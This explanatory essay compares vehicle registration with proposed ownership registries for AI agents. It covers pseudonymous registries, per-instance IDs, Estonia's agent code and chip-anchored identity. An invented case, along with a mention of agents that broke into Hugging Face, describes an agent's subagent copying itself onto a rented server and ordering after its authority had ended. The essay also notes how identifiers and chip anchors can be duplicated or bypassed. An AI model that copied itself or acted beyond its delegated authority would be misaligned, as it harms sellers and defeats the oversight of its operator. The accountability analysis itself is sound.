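# Ownership registries for AI agents that copy themselves and delegate

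## What vehicle registration does, and what changes when the thing registered is software

An ownership register for AI agents links running software to the person or company accountable for what it does. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing, buying and running code, with little supervision. Someone harmed by an agent may not know whose it was. In 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and could eventually be traced to OpenAI. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the case and warn that later attacks could be harder to attribute, because a malicious operator may hide their tracks or the agent may have no human operator. They propose a system similar to number plates, in which each agent carries an identifier that means little by itself, and someone with a complaint can ask a registry which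 legal person is accountable for the agent.

Vehicle registration has worked in roughly the same way for over a century. If a car knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can note the plate and the police can look it up. They find the name of someone who has an address and, if that person has obeyed the law, an insurer. This relies on several separate records, which people tend to speak of as one.

### The parts of the vehicle system

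| Part | What someone can learn from it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle identification number, which the manufacturer puts on the chassis | Which physical car this is, for as long as it exists | Who has the car now |
| Certificate of title, which American states issue | Who owns the car in property law, and often whether a lender has a claim on it | Who keeps or drives it |
| Registration and number plate | Whom to contact or fine over this car | Whether that person owns it, or was driving |
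| Driver's licence | Whether a person may drive, and what kinds of vehicle | Which car the person drives |
| Compulsory insurance | Which company pays the people a driver injures | Who was at fault |

Registration links a vehicle, identified by its chassis number, to a person, who holds a licence, and the plate is the visible part of that link. In the United Kingdom, *The Road Vehicles (Registration and Licensing) Regulations 2002* require a registration document that lists the plate number, vehicle identification number, engine number and chassis number alongside a name and address. A plate can move from one car to another, but the authorities must have the chance to inspect the car it came from. Insurance also depends on the register. A registered keeper without cover commits an offence in Britain, and special funds exist for the victims of uninsured drivers.

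The British register lists each vehicle's "keeper" rather than its owner. The keeper is the regular user, and usually the one who gets the parking tickets. According to carVertical, a firm that sells vehicle histories, a car on hire purchase belongs to the finance company until the buyer has paid in full, and a company car may have the employee as its registered keeper and the employer or a leasing company as its owner. Auto Express points out that the front of the registration certificate carries the words "this document is not proof of ownership". To prove ownership, a buyer shows a receipt or something like it. Full Fact's *Registering as a car's keeper doesn't automatically mean you don't own it* corrected a Facebook post that cited the phrase "registered keeper" as evidence that the authorities had taken people's cars away from them.

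A register that is silent about ownership works because the police and the victims mostly need a person they can reach and who has a duty to respond. The rules also give that person a reason to keep the entry correct. A keeper who sells a car to a garage stays legally responsible for it until the garage has reported the sale and the old details are off the record, according to DVLA (2021), the agency that runs the register in Great Britain. An outdated entry is therefore the named person's problem, and nobody else has to go looking for the change. (How far a vehicle's owner or a rental firm must pay for a driver's mistakes is a separate matter of liability law.)

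Registering a keeper looks like a better approach for AI agents than registering a title holder. One company may hold the rights in the underlying AI model, another may own the machines, and a third may have written the instructions, so property law gives no obvious answer to who owns the agent. A register needs an *owner of record*, the legal person it names as answerable for the agent, regardless of what that person owns.

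### Agents, subagents and copies

An agent is built around a model, a large file of numbers (the weights) that a company has produced by training. A computer uses the weights to turn an input, usually text, into an output. Other software turns some of the output into actions, such as loading a web page, filling in a form or running a program, then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. With written instructions, notes from earlier work (the agent's "memory") and some passwords or payment details, an agent can work for hours. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*.

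*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates four things that people often conflate when they say "agent": the model, the agent proper (a model with particular instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority that a principal has delegated to it. Each running process is an *instance*. The distinction matters for counting because the same configuration may run as thousands of instances at once, whereas under British vehicle law someone with 50 vehicles is the keeper of a fleet.

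An agent with a large job can start other agents to do parts of it. It sends a provider a request with instructions, and a new instance can begin work within seconds. Such a *subagent* has a narrower task and should have only the permissions that task requires. Otsuka and colleagues treat it as a defining constraint that each grant of authority must narrow the set of permitted actions.

A *copy* is a second running process made from the same model, instructions and memory as an existing agent. It starts with the same plans and, if the memory included the passwords, the same access. A seller receives the same order from the copy as the original would have sent. The two then diverge as each adds to its own memory. Hadfield and colleagues note that agents can also merge, and they want an identifier that would work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as for one that lasts 20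 years.

A single agent can depend on several companies at the same time. Suppose a business, the *deployer*, puts an agent to work using a model trained by one company, the *developer*, and runs it on servers rented from another, the *host*. The agent pays suppliers through a payment firm such as Stripe, whose digital wallet Link connects AI assistants to bank accounts. Each company sees part of what the agent does. The developer can see the text that goes in and out if the model runs on its own service, the host sees a rented machine and a bill, and the payment firm sees amounts and payees. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, the developer may see nothing. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that people can use and modify such models without the original developer's oversight or control.

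Agents that buy things for people are new and still handle very little of online trade. Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), which cites The New York Times. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, which would put the agents' share at about 0.05%. Agents' orders are growing very fast, though. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which uses order data from a company that screens purchases for fraud, puts them over those days at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season. Some of the bigger published figures measure something else, such as the 91% rise in AI traffic to American shops in Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), which counts people who clicked on a link from an AI service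 and may have done most of the rest themselves.

### Which assumptions fail

A car register relies on some facts about cars that nobody ever had to write into law.

British officials may ask to see a car to "make sure the vehicle exists", according to the government's guidance in *Vehicle registration*. Because a car is a single object, an official who checks its chassis number learns nearly everything the register needs to record about it. Inspecting an agent would establish much less. The official could watch one instance run without knowing how many others there were. It is also unclear whether an agent would count as the same one after somebody rewrote its instructions but left the model unchanged. Many organisations do not try to tell their agents apart. In figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identity, while 45.6% run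 them on shared API keys, secret strings that programs present to get access to a service, which don't identify the individual agent.

A car is also hard to duplicate. Criminals do copy number plates, but to profit from it they need a second car of the same make and colour, and someone to drive it. Duplicating software only requires copying files, and the copy includes any identifier or secret those files contain. A number stored inside an agent therefore doesn't single it out the way a number stamped into steel singles out a car. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to particular hardware. Such binding is possible, but it gives up some of the freedom to move work between machines that makes cloud computing cheap.

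Cars and agents also differ in location. A car is in one place, under one police force, and has to cross a border to leave the country. Registration rules can therefore be slow. When the United Kingdom registers a car that came from an EU country, for example, the 2002 Regulations allow two months to notify the authorities there. An agent in one country can have subagents in two others within a minute, and all of them may have finished and disappeared before a clerk could look at the record.

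The assumption that seems to me hardest to replace is that a car is visible when it does harm.

A car crash leaves a wreck, or at least witnesses who may remember part of the plate. An AI agent does its damage through other people's computers, leaving an account name, a network address or a payment record, which may not show that an agent was involved. Forter found that in the week of 23 November 2026, 80% of agents' orders went through shops' ordinary web pages, where agents fill in the same forms as human customers, and 20% went through a commerce protocol built for agents. In early September, the ordinary pages had only 15%. These figures come from one company, and much of the change may be due to a single product, Meta's Muse, which launched in September, uses the ordinary pages and placed 53% of agents' orders in the last week of the count. Even so, a register that depends on agents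 showing a number has to account for shops that never ask for one.

Some fixed points remain when the thing registered is software. Servers are in buildings and somebody pays for them, money moves through accounts, and a company that deploys an agent has an address. Most proposals for identifying agents try to tie the software to one of these.

### A purchasing agent that copies itself

An invented case shows how the failures combine. A small import company with $60,000 in assets registers an agent to order goods on its behalf. The agent starts 12 subagents at two cloud providers to divide up the work. The seventh subagent rents a server at a third provider and starts a copy of itself there. The copy's authority to order ends, but it keeps ordering, and sellers lose $900,000.

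By this point, 14 instances have run: the original, its 12 subagents and the copy. The company registered one of them. A seller with an unpaid order from the copy may have no number to look up. Even if the seller finds the company, everything it has would cover less than seven cents of each dollar lost. All of this can happen without anyone intending harm, and the company can truthfully say that it never asked for a copy.

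Whoever designs a register has to settle the following, more or less in this order, because the early choices limit the later ones:

1. What gets a number. It could be the company, the purchasing agent, each of the 14 instances, or the machines they run on.
2. Whom the register names as owner of record, and who may look up the name. The police, a seller with an unpaid order and a rival importer have very different claims to see it.
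3. How the 12 subagents and the copy get into the record, given that the seventh subagent started the copy without anyone at the company knowing.
4. Who runs the register when the three providers may be in three countries, one of which may have no register at all.
5. What the third provider must find out before it rents a server to a customer that is itself a piece of software.
6. What a seller checks before shipping, and how the seller could discover that the copy's authority has ended.
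7. Which records lead from an unpaid order back through the copy, the rented server and the seventh subagent to the company, and who has to keep them.
8. Who answers if that trail breaks off, or if the company, the developer and the third provider all blame one another.
9. Where the other $840,000 comes from.

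## Choosing what gets a number: the running copy, the device or the owner

The import company's purchasing agent ended up as 14 instances on machines at several providers. A register could give a number to every instance, every machine, the agent as the company set it up, or only the company. Numbering smaller units lets an investigator learn more about what happened, but it also creates more entries that somebody has to keep correct.

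In 2024, academic researchers argued for numbering the running copies of an agent. In 2026, Estonia's government chose a code for the person behind the agent, and Christopher Drake, who runs a company that enrols AI agents, proposed tying an agent's number to a security chip.

### One number per instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, similar to an aircraft's tail number. "Boeing 747" describes a type of aircraft, while a tail number identifies one particular plane, so a regulator or an airline can look up its repairs and past incidents. An AI system's published documentation, like a description of the 747, covers every instance. But two instances can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions, or if one malfunctions or is hijacked by an attacker.

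The ID would have two parts. One is a unique identifier, which could be as simple as a code for the AI system followed by a code for the instance. The other is a set of attributes, meaning anything someone dealing with the instance may want to know. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest the system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances this one came from or started. They would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, for example when a company lets an AI system deal with critical infrastructure, and perhaps only government authorities should see it.

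An instance in this sense is roughly a chat session, with one user and one history of interaction. If the user asks a chatbot to retry an answer, the old and new answers can each lead to a separate conversation, so they count as two instances. This makes sense for tracing, because the two conversations can diverge. But it also means a user can create several instances in a minute without meaning to copy an agent.

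The company that runs the AI system for its users, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, would issue the ID, since it can usually see when a new session starts. It would attach the ID to every request the agent sends to a bank, a booking site or another service. The service would need to know that nobody had changed the ID on the way, that the company named as its issuer had issued it, and that it belonged to this instance. Chan and colleagues think existing technology could do most of this, with encrypted connections, digital signatures and a standard for attaching signed statements to content. They leave aside whether the service should trust the issuer and whether the information in the ID is accurate.

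There has to be a reason to show an ID, and the paper suggests several incentives. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an AI system makes a large transfer. Services could admit agents without an ID but limit how many requests they send. Plugin makers could also require an ID. In 2024, agents struggled with ordinary web pages and did better through plugins, which are interfaces made for AI systems.

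The plugin incentive is weaker than it was, because agents in Forter's figures now place most of their orders through shops' ordinary pages. As a fallback for such agents, Chan and colleagues proposed demanding an ID from any visitor who fails a CAPTCHA, a test meant to separate people from software. They warned that software was already getting better at passing these tests.

The paper lists other limits. The scheme depends on a company that runs the agent, so someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has nobody to issue the ID. A free automated service might fill the gap, as Let's Encrypt does for website certificates, but the paper leaves the details to later work. The issuing company can also miss new instances. A user can paste one session's contents into another, which breaks the link between them, or combine two instances in software that the company never sees. People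 can lend an ID to someone else. If the checks fail, an attacker's agent can pass for somebody else's, and an innocent user may lack the expertise to show that the ID was wrong. Businesses could also track a long-lived agent from site to site, much as they track people with cookies.

One of Chan and colleagues' examples suggests that the benefit may be modest. A user has an agent start several subagents that make scam phone calls, and the police follow the IDs back to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing network addresses, in which case the IDs would mostly save time. They therefore recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people.

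Since then, writers on the subject have tended to account for individual instances but link them to something more durable, as Hadfield and colleagues do with their registry. Practice has changed less, and the many organisations that still run their agents on shared keys may be unable to tell their own instances apart, let alone report them.

### One code per person

A register could number the person instead of the software. Beyer (2026), in *Problem Statement for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance*, argues that existing identity systems authenticate software but have no model for linking it to the human who authorised it. Estonia's government has gone furthest in trying to build such a link.

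In June 2026 Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan to create official digital identities for AI agents. The Estonian Government's announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), describes agents that act for people, companies or organisations within limits that others can check. An owner might allow an agent to view data without changing it, prepare a document, draw up a payment, or spend up to a fixed amount. The plan was meant to let people use an AI assistant without giving it all of their own access.

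*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) says that nobody is currently proposing legal rights for software, though some of the press understood the plan that way. Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, wrote the essay as a personal view. He explains the plan using Estonia's personal code, an 11-digit number that every resident has. Government registries, banks and pharmacies all file their records under it. The code isn't secret, and it is no use to a thief without the person's ID card or phone and its PIN.

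Estonians also use these codes to act for one another. An accountant who files a company's tax return logs in under her own code, and the tax board's system records what the company has allowed her to do and until when. An agent that does the same job today logs in as its user, so the tax board cannot tell that software did the work or what the user allowed it to do.

As a fix, Ilves describes a second code for each person who wants one. It would have the same format as the personal code but probably start with a 9, and it would be kept in a separate register and tied to its owner. The owner would attach permissions to the code and choose which software could act under it, so one code could serve many agents. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, who held the same government post before him, as saying that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a given day and needs one separate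 identity to entrust to all of them.

The government then narrowed the plan. Its first version let individuals and companies register, with several agents for each person. By late October, only individuals would be able to register at first, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which relays a report by the public broadcaster ERR. The government would review how that worked before deciding whether to expand the plan.

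Cybernetica, a company that helped to design Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of comments on the draft law. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, warned that it could be dangerous if adopted unchanged, and advised the ministries not to approve it. The State Chancellery was the only government body that approved the draft, and no ministry did so by the deadline.

The most specific objection came from Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, who said that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person can with an Estonian ID card. If the protection were weaker and people gave their agents broad powers, the whole system could become less secure.

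This is a serious problem for any register that gives agents a number, and it follows from Ilves's distinction between an address and a lock. An Estonian's ID card is safe partly because a person has to type the PIN. An agent that works overnight has to be able to use its secret without a person there, and whoever copies the agent's files may get the secret too. Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry, replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply addresses the worry about robots with rights but barely addresses Ansper's point.

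The cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that it would amend the Public Information Act and let people register an agent code. The bill may differ from the draft that Cybernetica had read. According to the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости (*Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026), it is meant to make clear whether a person or an agent performed an action, and to keep the agent's actions safe, controllable and linked to a particular person. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt. The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must still pass the bill for it to become law, and no vote there was known of by early December 2026.

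"One agent each" and Ilves's "one identity for many agents" sound like different rules. If the law allowed one agent per person, someone with 30 agents would have to leave 29 of them off the register. If it allowed one code per person, all 30 could act under the same code, and the tax board could tell that an agent had acted but perhaps not which one. Vahtras's statement that the codes do not identify the agents themselves fits the second reading better, in which case "one agent" may just be a loose way of saying "one code". The text of the law should settle which rule applies, because an owner who misreads it could wrongly think that 29 agents are covered.

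Either way, the import company gets nothing from the first phase, since companies cannot register.

### A number tied to a chip

Numbers tend to multiply when they are free to create. In February 2026 a researcher at the security firm Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and traced them to about 17,000 people. That is about 88 agents per person, according to Realeyes, which has an interest in the matter because it sells identity checks. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party creates many identities to look like a crowd. Banning one of those identities does little because its owner can switch to another.

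Tying each identity to a piece of hardware should make this expensive. Drake (2026) has submitted such a design, *Agent Identity Registry System*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, and the IETF hasn't adopted this one. Drake's company, 1id.com, already enrols agents under a version of the scheme.

The best-known hardware anchor for an agent's identity is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most modern PCs. The chip can sign messages with a secret key that it never reveals, so someone who copies every file on the computer still doesn't have the key. To enrol an agent, a registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for a key that belongs to that chip alone. It then sends a challenge that only this chip can answer, and has the chip create another key for everyday signing. A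 fingerprint of the chip's own key goes into a central index. If another identity already uses that chip, the registrar has to refuse the enrolment.

Drake originally claimed that "creating N identities requires N distinct physical devices". He wrote this in the April 2026 version of *Agent Identity Registry* and kept it in the May version, but both versions listed virtual TPMs among the acceptable anchors. A virtual TPM is software that imitates the chip, and cloud companies provide it to customers who rent a machine. The company can create as many as it likes, so the claim could not have been true of every anchor on Drake's list.

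By October he had narrowed it. The current version sorts anchors into five tiers and claims physical scarcity for only two of them.

| Tier | What holds the key | Does each further identity need another physical unit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereign | A physical TPM | Yes, as a rule |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security token | Yes, as a rule |
| Enclave | A protected area of a processor | No |
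| Virtual | A virtual TPM or a cloud provider's key service | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

Owners and registrars can get round the rule even in the top two tiers. The owner of a TPM can reset the secret from which the chip derives its key, and if the manufacturer then certifies the new key, the same chip can support a second identity. A dishonest registrar can do more damage by inventing fingerprints for chips that do not exist, which the central index cannot detect because it only looks for duplicates. Drake accepts this, and proposes audits and the removal of registrars who cheat. He now writes in his draft that the system relies on identities being costly to get and accountable in use, "not on a fixed ratio of identities to devices".

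That claim is weaker but perhaps still useful. Security tokens sell for tens of dollars each, so someone who wanted 1,000 identities at the portable tier would spend tens of thousands of dollars. This would discourage a spammer, but probably not someone who expects to steal $900,000 with a handful of identities.

A more basic difficulty is that limiting identities doesn't limit copies. A computer with one chip can run many instances, all of which can use the chip to sign. Drake warns that the hardware does not stop a compromised agent or computer from using its own key. He also doesn't intend every instance to have a number. In his scheme an identity belongs to an "independently accountable actor", which may have several chips as backups and may outlast all of them. The chip is therefore less like a chassis number than a car key that nobody can duplicate. It shows who has control, but not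 how many instances are running.

Hardware does help when a copy moves to another machine. If the import company's original agent had signed its orders with a chip in the company's office, the copy on the rented server could not have signed as the original unless it got the office computer to sign for it. A seller who required that signature would have had grounds to refuse the copy's order.

The draft has awkward consequences for an ownership register. The central record contains no contact details for the person or company running the agent, and an agent can enrol without any human operator, so a victim could identify the chip involved and still have nobody to contact. No authority may cancel an identity, although a seller can refuse to deal with it. If an agent's only chip breaks, its owner permanently loses control of the identity. Drake intends this to protect against thieves who pretend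 to have lost a device. A chip that has backed one identity can never back another, so a person who buys the computer second-hand can't enrol it at the sovereign tier.

The technology is also young. Drake describes his company's service as a beta version and has tried the current method of enrolling TPMs only as a proof of concept, on four chips.

### How many entries the purchasing agent needs

The United States registers some drones by owner and others by device. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's rules as of 2025, a person who flies only for recreation registers once and marks every drone they own with the same number, while someone who flies commercially has to register each drone separately. A drone that weighs 250 grams or less needs no registration if its owner flies it only for recreation.

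With a hobbyist's drone, it is usually enough to know whom to contact. A commercial operator may have a fleet and several pilots, so it matters which aircraft was over the airport. Registering hobbyists by owner has needed some adjustment, though. When the agency began to require most drones to broadcast an identifying signal in flight, recreational owners kept a single registration number but had to list the serial numbers of their drones or transmitters under it.

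Estonia's first phase resembles the recreational half of this system because one code covers a private person and whatever software they use. The purchasing agent belongs in the commercial half. Its 14 instances produce very different totals depending on what the register counts.

| What gets the number | Entries needed | What the number on the copy's order would reveal | What makes an entry out of date |
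| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company | 1 | Whom to ask for the money | The company moves, merges or closes |
| The agent as the company set it up | 1 | Which of the company's agents the copy came from | The company replaces or retires the agent |
| Each physical machine | At least 3, at most 14 | Which machine sent the order | A provider moves the work to another machine |
| Each instance | 14 | Which running process sent the order | The process ends, perhaps within minutes |

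The figure for machines is a range because a cloud provider may put several instances on one computer or give each its own, and the customer often can't tell which. Under Drake's scheme, the company could also enrol the whole operation as one actor, with a single security token in its office, which would bring the count back to one.

If the company ran a similar job on each of 250 working days, at fourteen instance entries per job, it would generate 3,500 instance entries a year while still having one entry for itself. Most of the 3,500 would describe processes that no longer existed.

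How much this matters depends on how quickly news of a change reaches the register. If instances run for an average of *L* minutes and notice that one has ended arrives *d* minutes late, the share of instances wrongly listed as running is *d* / (*L* + *d*). With ten-minute instances and a ten-minute delay, half the list is wrong. For agents that last 20 milliseconds, a one-second delay would make about 98% of the list wrong. By contrast, a company that changes its address every five years and reports it a month late has a wrong entry less than 2% of the time.

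Automatic reporting would make the delay much shorter. If the notice took one second, the error for ten-minute instances would fall below 0.2%. But this works only for instances that somebody reports. The import company didn't know about the copy, and the third provider may have seen only a customer renting a server. A register of instances could have 13 accurate entries and lack the one that the sellers needed. A missing entry is worse than a stale one because faster reporting can't correct it.

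What an investigator needs to identify also depends on the task. A seller who wants payment needs to know which company placed the order, but not which instance. Someone who wants to block one of the company's agents without blocking the rest needs that agent's number. An investigator who wants to know why the copy kept ordering after its authority ended, or whether a thief was using the company's passwords, needs a record of the individual instance. That record does not have to be in a public register, because the investigator can get it from the companies that ran the instances, provided they kept it and it includes the agent's number.

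A reasonable rule is to register the longest-lived thing that still separates the cases an investigator must treat differently, and to register anything smaller only where somebody can report every change. For a private person with an assistant that reads email and compares phone plans, the registry should probably list the person. For a business whose agents spend money, it should list the business and each agent the business sets up, so the import company would have two entries. Whoever runs the individual instances would record their numbers in its own logs, under the agent's number. A bank could still ask for an instance's number before accepting a large transfer, because the instance is running at that moment and its number doesn't have to stay correct for long.

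## Naming the owner and deciding who may look the owner up

The import company needs two entries in a register, one for itself and one for its purchasing agent. Anyone can type a company's name into a form, so someone who doesn't plan to pay for their orders can register under another company's name. Before accepting the entry, the registry has to check that the company exists and that the applicant may act for it. It also needs a way to recognise the agent later, because an identification number alone is easy to copy. Once the company's name is in the register, somebody has to decide who may read it.

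### Tying an agent's key to a person

Software usually proves its identity with a key pair, two very large numbers that a program generates together. An agent keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign an order, the agent's software combines the private key with the text of the order to produce a third number, the signature. A seller checks the signature by putting it, the order and the public key into a standard formula. The check passes only if someone signed that exact text with the matching private key, so it fails if anyone changes the quantity from 10 to 100 after signing. Working out the private key from the public one should take far more computing power than anyone has.

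A valid signature shows that the signer had the key, but not who the signer was. The registry has to supply that link, and a registration could run as follows:

1. The registry checks the owner. For a private person, this usually means an identity document and a live picture of their face. For a company, it means an entry in the official company register and evidence that the applicant may act for the company.
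2. The agent's software generates a key pair. The private key stays on the owner's machine.
3. The registry sends a random number and the agent signs it. This shows that the applicant has the private key and didn't just copy someone else's public key.
4. The owner confirms, with a signature of their own, that the agent is theirs. Otherwise a stranger could register an agent under the import company's name.
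5. The registry issues a *credential*, a digitally signed statement that a third party can check. Here it states that the agent with this public key belongs to a verified person. It may or may not include the person's name.

The weak point is the private key, because a thief who copies it can run any program and sign the results as the registered agent. The signatures will be valid even though the registry recorded a different person and a different program. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, try to close this gap by having the agent prove which program is running and who started it.

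An agent's owner first goes to an approved institution, which checks the owner's identity and signs a credential. The owner then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows mathematically that a statement is true, in this case "I hold a valid credential", without revealing the facts behind it. A blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read and nobody can quietly alter, stores the owner's user number and public key but not the owner's name. The owner's computer then builds an identifier for the agent from a fingerprint of its program code, a fingerprint of its settings, the user number and a readable label. (A fingerprint is a short string that changes completely if the file changes.) The owner signs a request to add the agent, and the ledger's software checks the signature and lists the agent under that user number.

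To show who is operating the agent, the computer takes a picture of the operator's face and reduces it to 128 numbers. It compares this list, **a**, with a list **b** that it stored at registration, and accepts the operator if

(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|) ≥ τ,

that is, if the two lists point in nearly the same direction. A second zero-knowledge proof then shows other parties that the faces matched without showing them either face.

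Making the proofs takes much longer than checking them. On a computer with Apple's M1 chip, the prototype took 15 seconds to prove the face match, 31 seconds to prove that the settings were the registered ones, and about 40 seconds to prove each step of the agent's work. Checking the proof took less than a tenth of a second. In the test, each step added about 250 kilobytes to the proof. At these rates, proving 100 steps would take more than an hour and produce a proof of about 25 megabytes.

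The guarantees have limits. The face condition only requires two lists of numbers to match, so someone who has stolen the stored list could submit it as the new picture, unless something else shows that the picture came from a live camera. The code fingerprint covers the program on the owner's machine, but the model that makes most of the decisions may run on another company's servers. For that part, Lin and colleagues prove only that an answer came from the named server. Because a company has no face, the import company would have to register an employee's, and register another when that employee left.

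For most registers, the five ordinary steps plus a well-protected key are probably enough. The additional proofs may suit an agent that makes a few large transfers while its owner is at the computer, but they don't suit one that sends hundreds of small orders overnight.

### Showing the name to everyone

The most obvious rule is to put the owner's name in the credential, so that every seller sees it with the order. Much of the software businesses buy to manage their agents rests on a similar idea. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) report in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* that companies such as Okta and Ping Identity register each agent under a verified person or organisation and let the operator watch what it does. They warn that this evidence comes from vendors, so it shows what the industry sells rather than what researchers agree on. Other schemes, often called "Know Your Agent", publish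 an agent's owner and track record so that strangers can decide whether to trust it.

When the owner's name is public, a seller with an unpaid invoice can write to the company the same afternoon. The seller can also refuse all of the company's other agents and tell competing sellers to do the same.

A company's name is rarely much of a secret, since many countries publish the names of companies and their directors. But the import company might want to hide whom it buys from. A marketplace that saw the company's name on every order could compile a list of its suppliers and use it to compete with the company. A private person has more to lose, because their agent may book a clinic appointment in the morning and look for a divorce lawyer in the afternoon. Neither business needs the person's legal name just to answer a question about prices.

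### A different number for each seller

Hadfield and colleagues would keep the name out of ordinary transactions. The identifier that an agent gets from their registry is a *pairwise pseudonym*, which differs for each counterparty. They leave the method open, but a registry could compute the number as

*p* = *H*(*k*, *a*, *s*),

where *a* is the agent's internal number, *s* is the seller, *k* is a secret that only the registry has, and *H* is a function whose output looks random. The same agent always shows the same number to the same seller, who can therefore recognise a returning customer. A second seller gets an unrelated number, and the two sellers cannot tell from the numbers that they have the same customer.

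A car shows the same number plate to everybody, so if it leaves three petrol stations without paying, the stations can compare records and find that it was the same car. Pairwise numbers are different for each seller, so three sellers with unpaid orders from the import company's copy could not do this, and each might write off its loss as a single bad customer. Only the registry could link the three orders. The scheme therefore needs a way for sellers to report bad debts to the registry and for the registry to warn other sellers, or merchants will lose one of their cheapest defences.

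The numbers also give customers less privacy than the formula implies. Anyone who sees two orders for delivery to the same warehouse can tell that they have the same customer, even if the pseudonyms differ.

A seller may need to know more than that an owner exists. For this, Hadfield and colleagues add an "agent profile", which the owner files with the registry in advance. It would normally contain:

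- an "agent bill of materials", with the models the agent uses, the tests they have been through and the company that provides the agent;
- the principal's identity;
- the authorisation, meaning what the agent may do and who approved it;
- other details that matter in a particular trade, such as what the agent is trying to achieve.

Sellers would choose how much of this to check. A seller of printer paper might ignore identity, another seller might confirm only that the pseudonym exists, and a bank might demand the authorisation and the principal's name before a large transfer. A neutral third party could hold the more sensitive data and release it only through due process of law after an agent had caused harm. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 25 participants in August 2026. According to Hadfield and colleagues, it would need no new legislation and could start with companies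 adopting existing standards.

Hadfield and colleagues don't settle when a counterparty may learn who owns an agent. They write that counterparties could trace an agent by sending the registry a request "as necessary", but also that the link between pseudonym and person might stay in escrow until there was due process. The difference matters to sellers with small claims. If the $900,000 in unpaid orders consisted of 300 orders, the average loss would be $3,000, and many sellers would give up before paying a lawyer to get a court order for a name.

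Britain's vehicle register has a rule in between. Under the 2002 Regulations, the police can see a keeper's details, and so can anyone who shows "reasonable cause" for wanting them. Private car park operators use the reasonable-cause route millions of times a year to send parking charges. They pay a small fee for each request and don't need a judge's approval.

For agents, the equivalent could be a seller who sends the registry a signed order and an unpaid invoice. The registry can check the agent's signature automatically, but it can't easily tell whether the debt is real. A rival importer might open a shop, wait for the agent to buy something and then falsely report that the agent hadn't paid. But the rival would have to file the report under its own verified name, and the registry could tell the import company who had asked. With those safeguards, the risk seems reasonable when the owner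 is a company. For a private person, the registry could ask for stronger evidence, or forward the seller's demand first and reveal the name only if the person ignored it.

### Splitting the record between two agencies

The Chinese design that He and colleagues describe hides the name from every business. It gives the state the tracing power and splits the records between two government bodies. The first author runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the system and owns part of the company that operates it. The other authors work for public bodies that take part in it.

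He and colleagues accept that watching agents, giving them public reputations, and blocking harmful actions in advance all help hold agents accountable. But they argue that only tracing an action to a legal person gives a victim a legal remedy. Someone could watch an anonymous agent in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue. Ruining an agent's reputation doesn't compensate the victim, and some harmful actions will get past any system for blocking them.

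This is right about lawsuits but too strong about compensation. A cardholder can often get a fraudulent payment reversed without learning who made it, and in Britain a fund compensates people injured by untraced drivers. Tracing the person responsible matters most when no such arrangement exists, or when somebody has to stop them from doing it again.

A person first verifies their identity through an application run by the State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The application sends them to an identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which checks their face and returns a confirmation and a reference number, but no name. The person does this once, then registers a public key with the State Information Center for each agent. The center issues a credential stating that the agent belongs to a verified person. The China Internet Network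 Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, gives the agent an address that looks like an email address. Subagents that use the same connection software share their parent's key.

| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry of Public Security | The person's name and reference number | Any record of the person's agents |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents registered under it | The person's name |
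| China Internet Network Information Center | The agent's address and public key | The name and the reference number |
| A shop or service that the agent uses | The agent's address and a record of its calls | The name and the reference number |

To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the State Information Center to hand over the reference number. It then compels the ministry to disclose whose number it is, so only the authority can link the name to the agent.

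The reference number is also a pairwise pseudonym. The ministry would give each service a different number for the same person, so other services couldn't recognise the person by it. The number doesn't hide the agent from sellers, though, because the agent's address is the same everywhere. Sellers in China could therefore compare unpaid orders, as the petrol stations do. They could also pool their records into a profile of the agent and perhaps guess the owner, for example if the agent books appointments for a single household.

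The split protects against a thief or a dishonest employee. The ministry holds the names and the Center holds the agent records, so someone who steals from only one of them can't tell who owns which agent. A theft from a single combined registry would expose both. The benefit is much smaller for companies, since a different body verifies them and, as He and colleagues note, their identities are already largely public.

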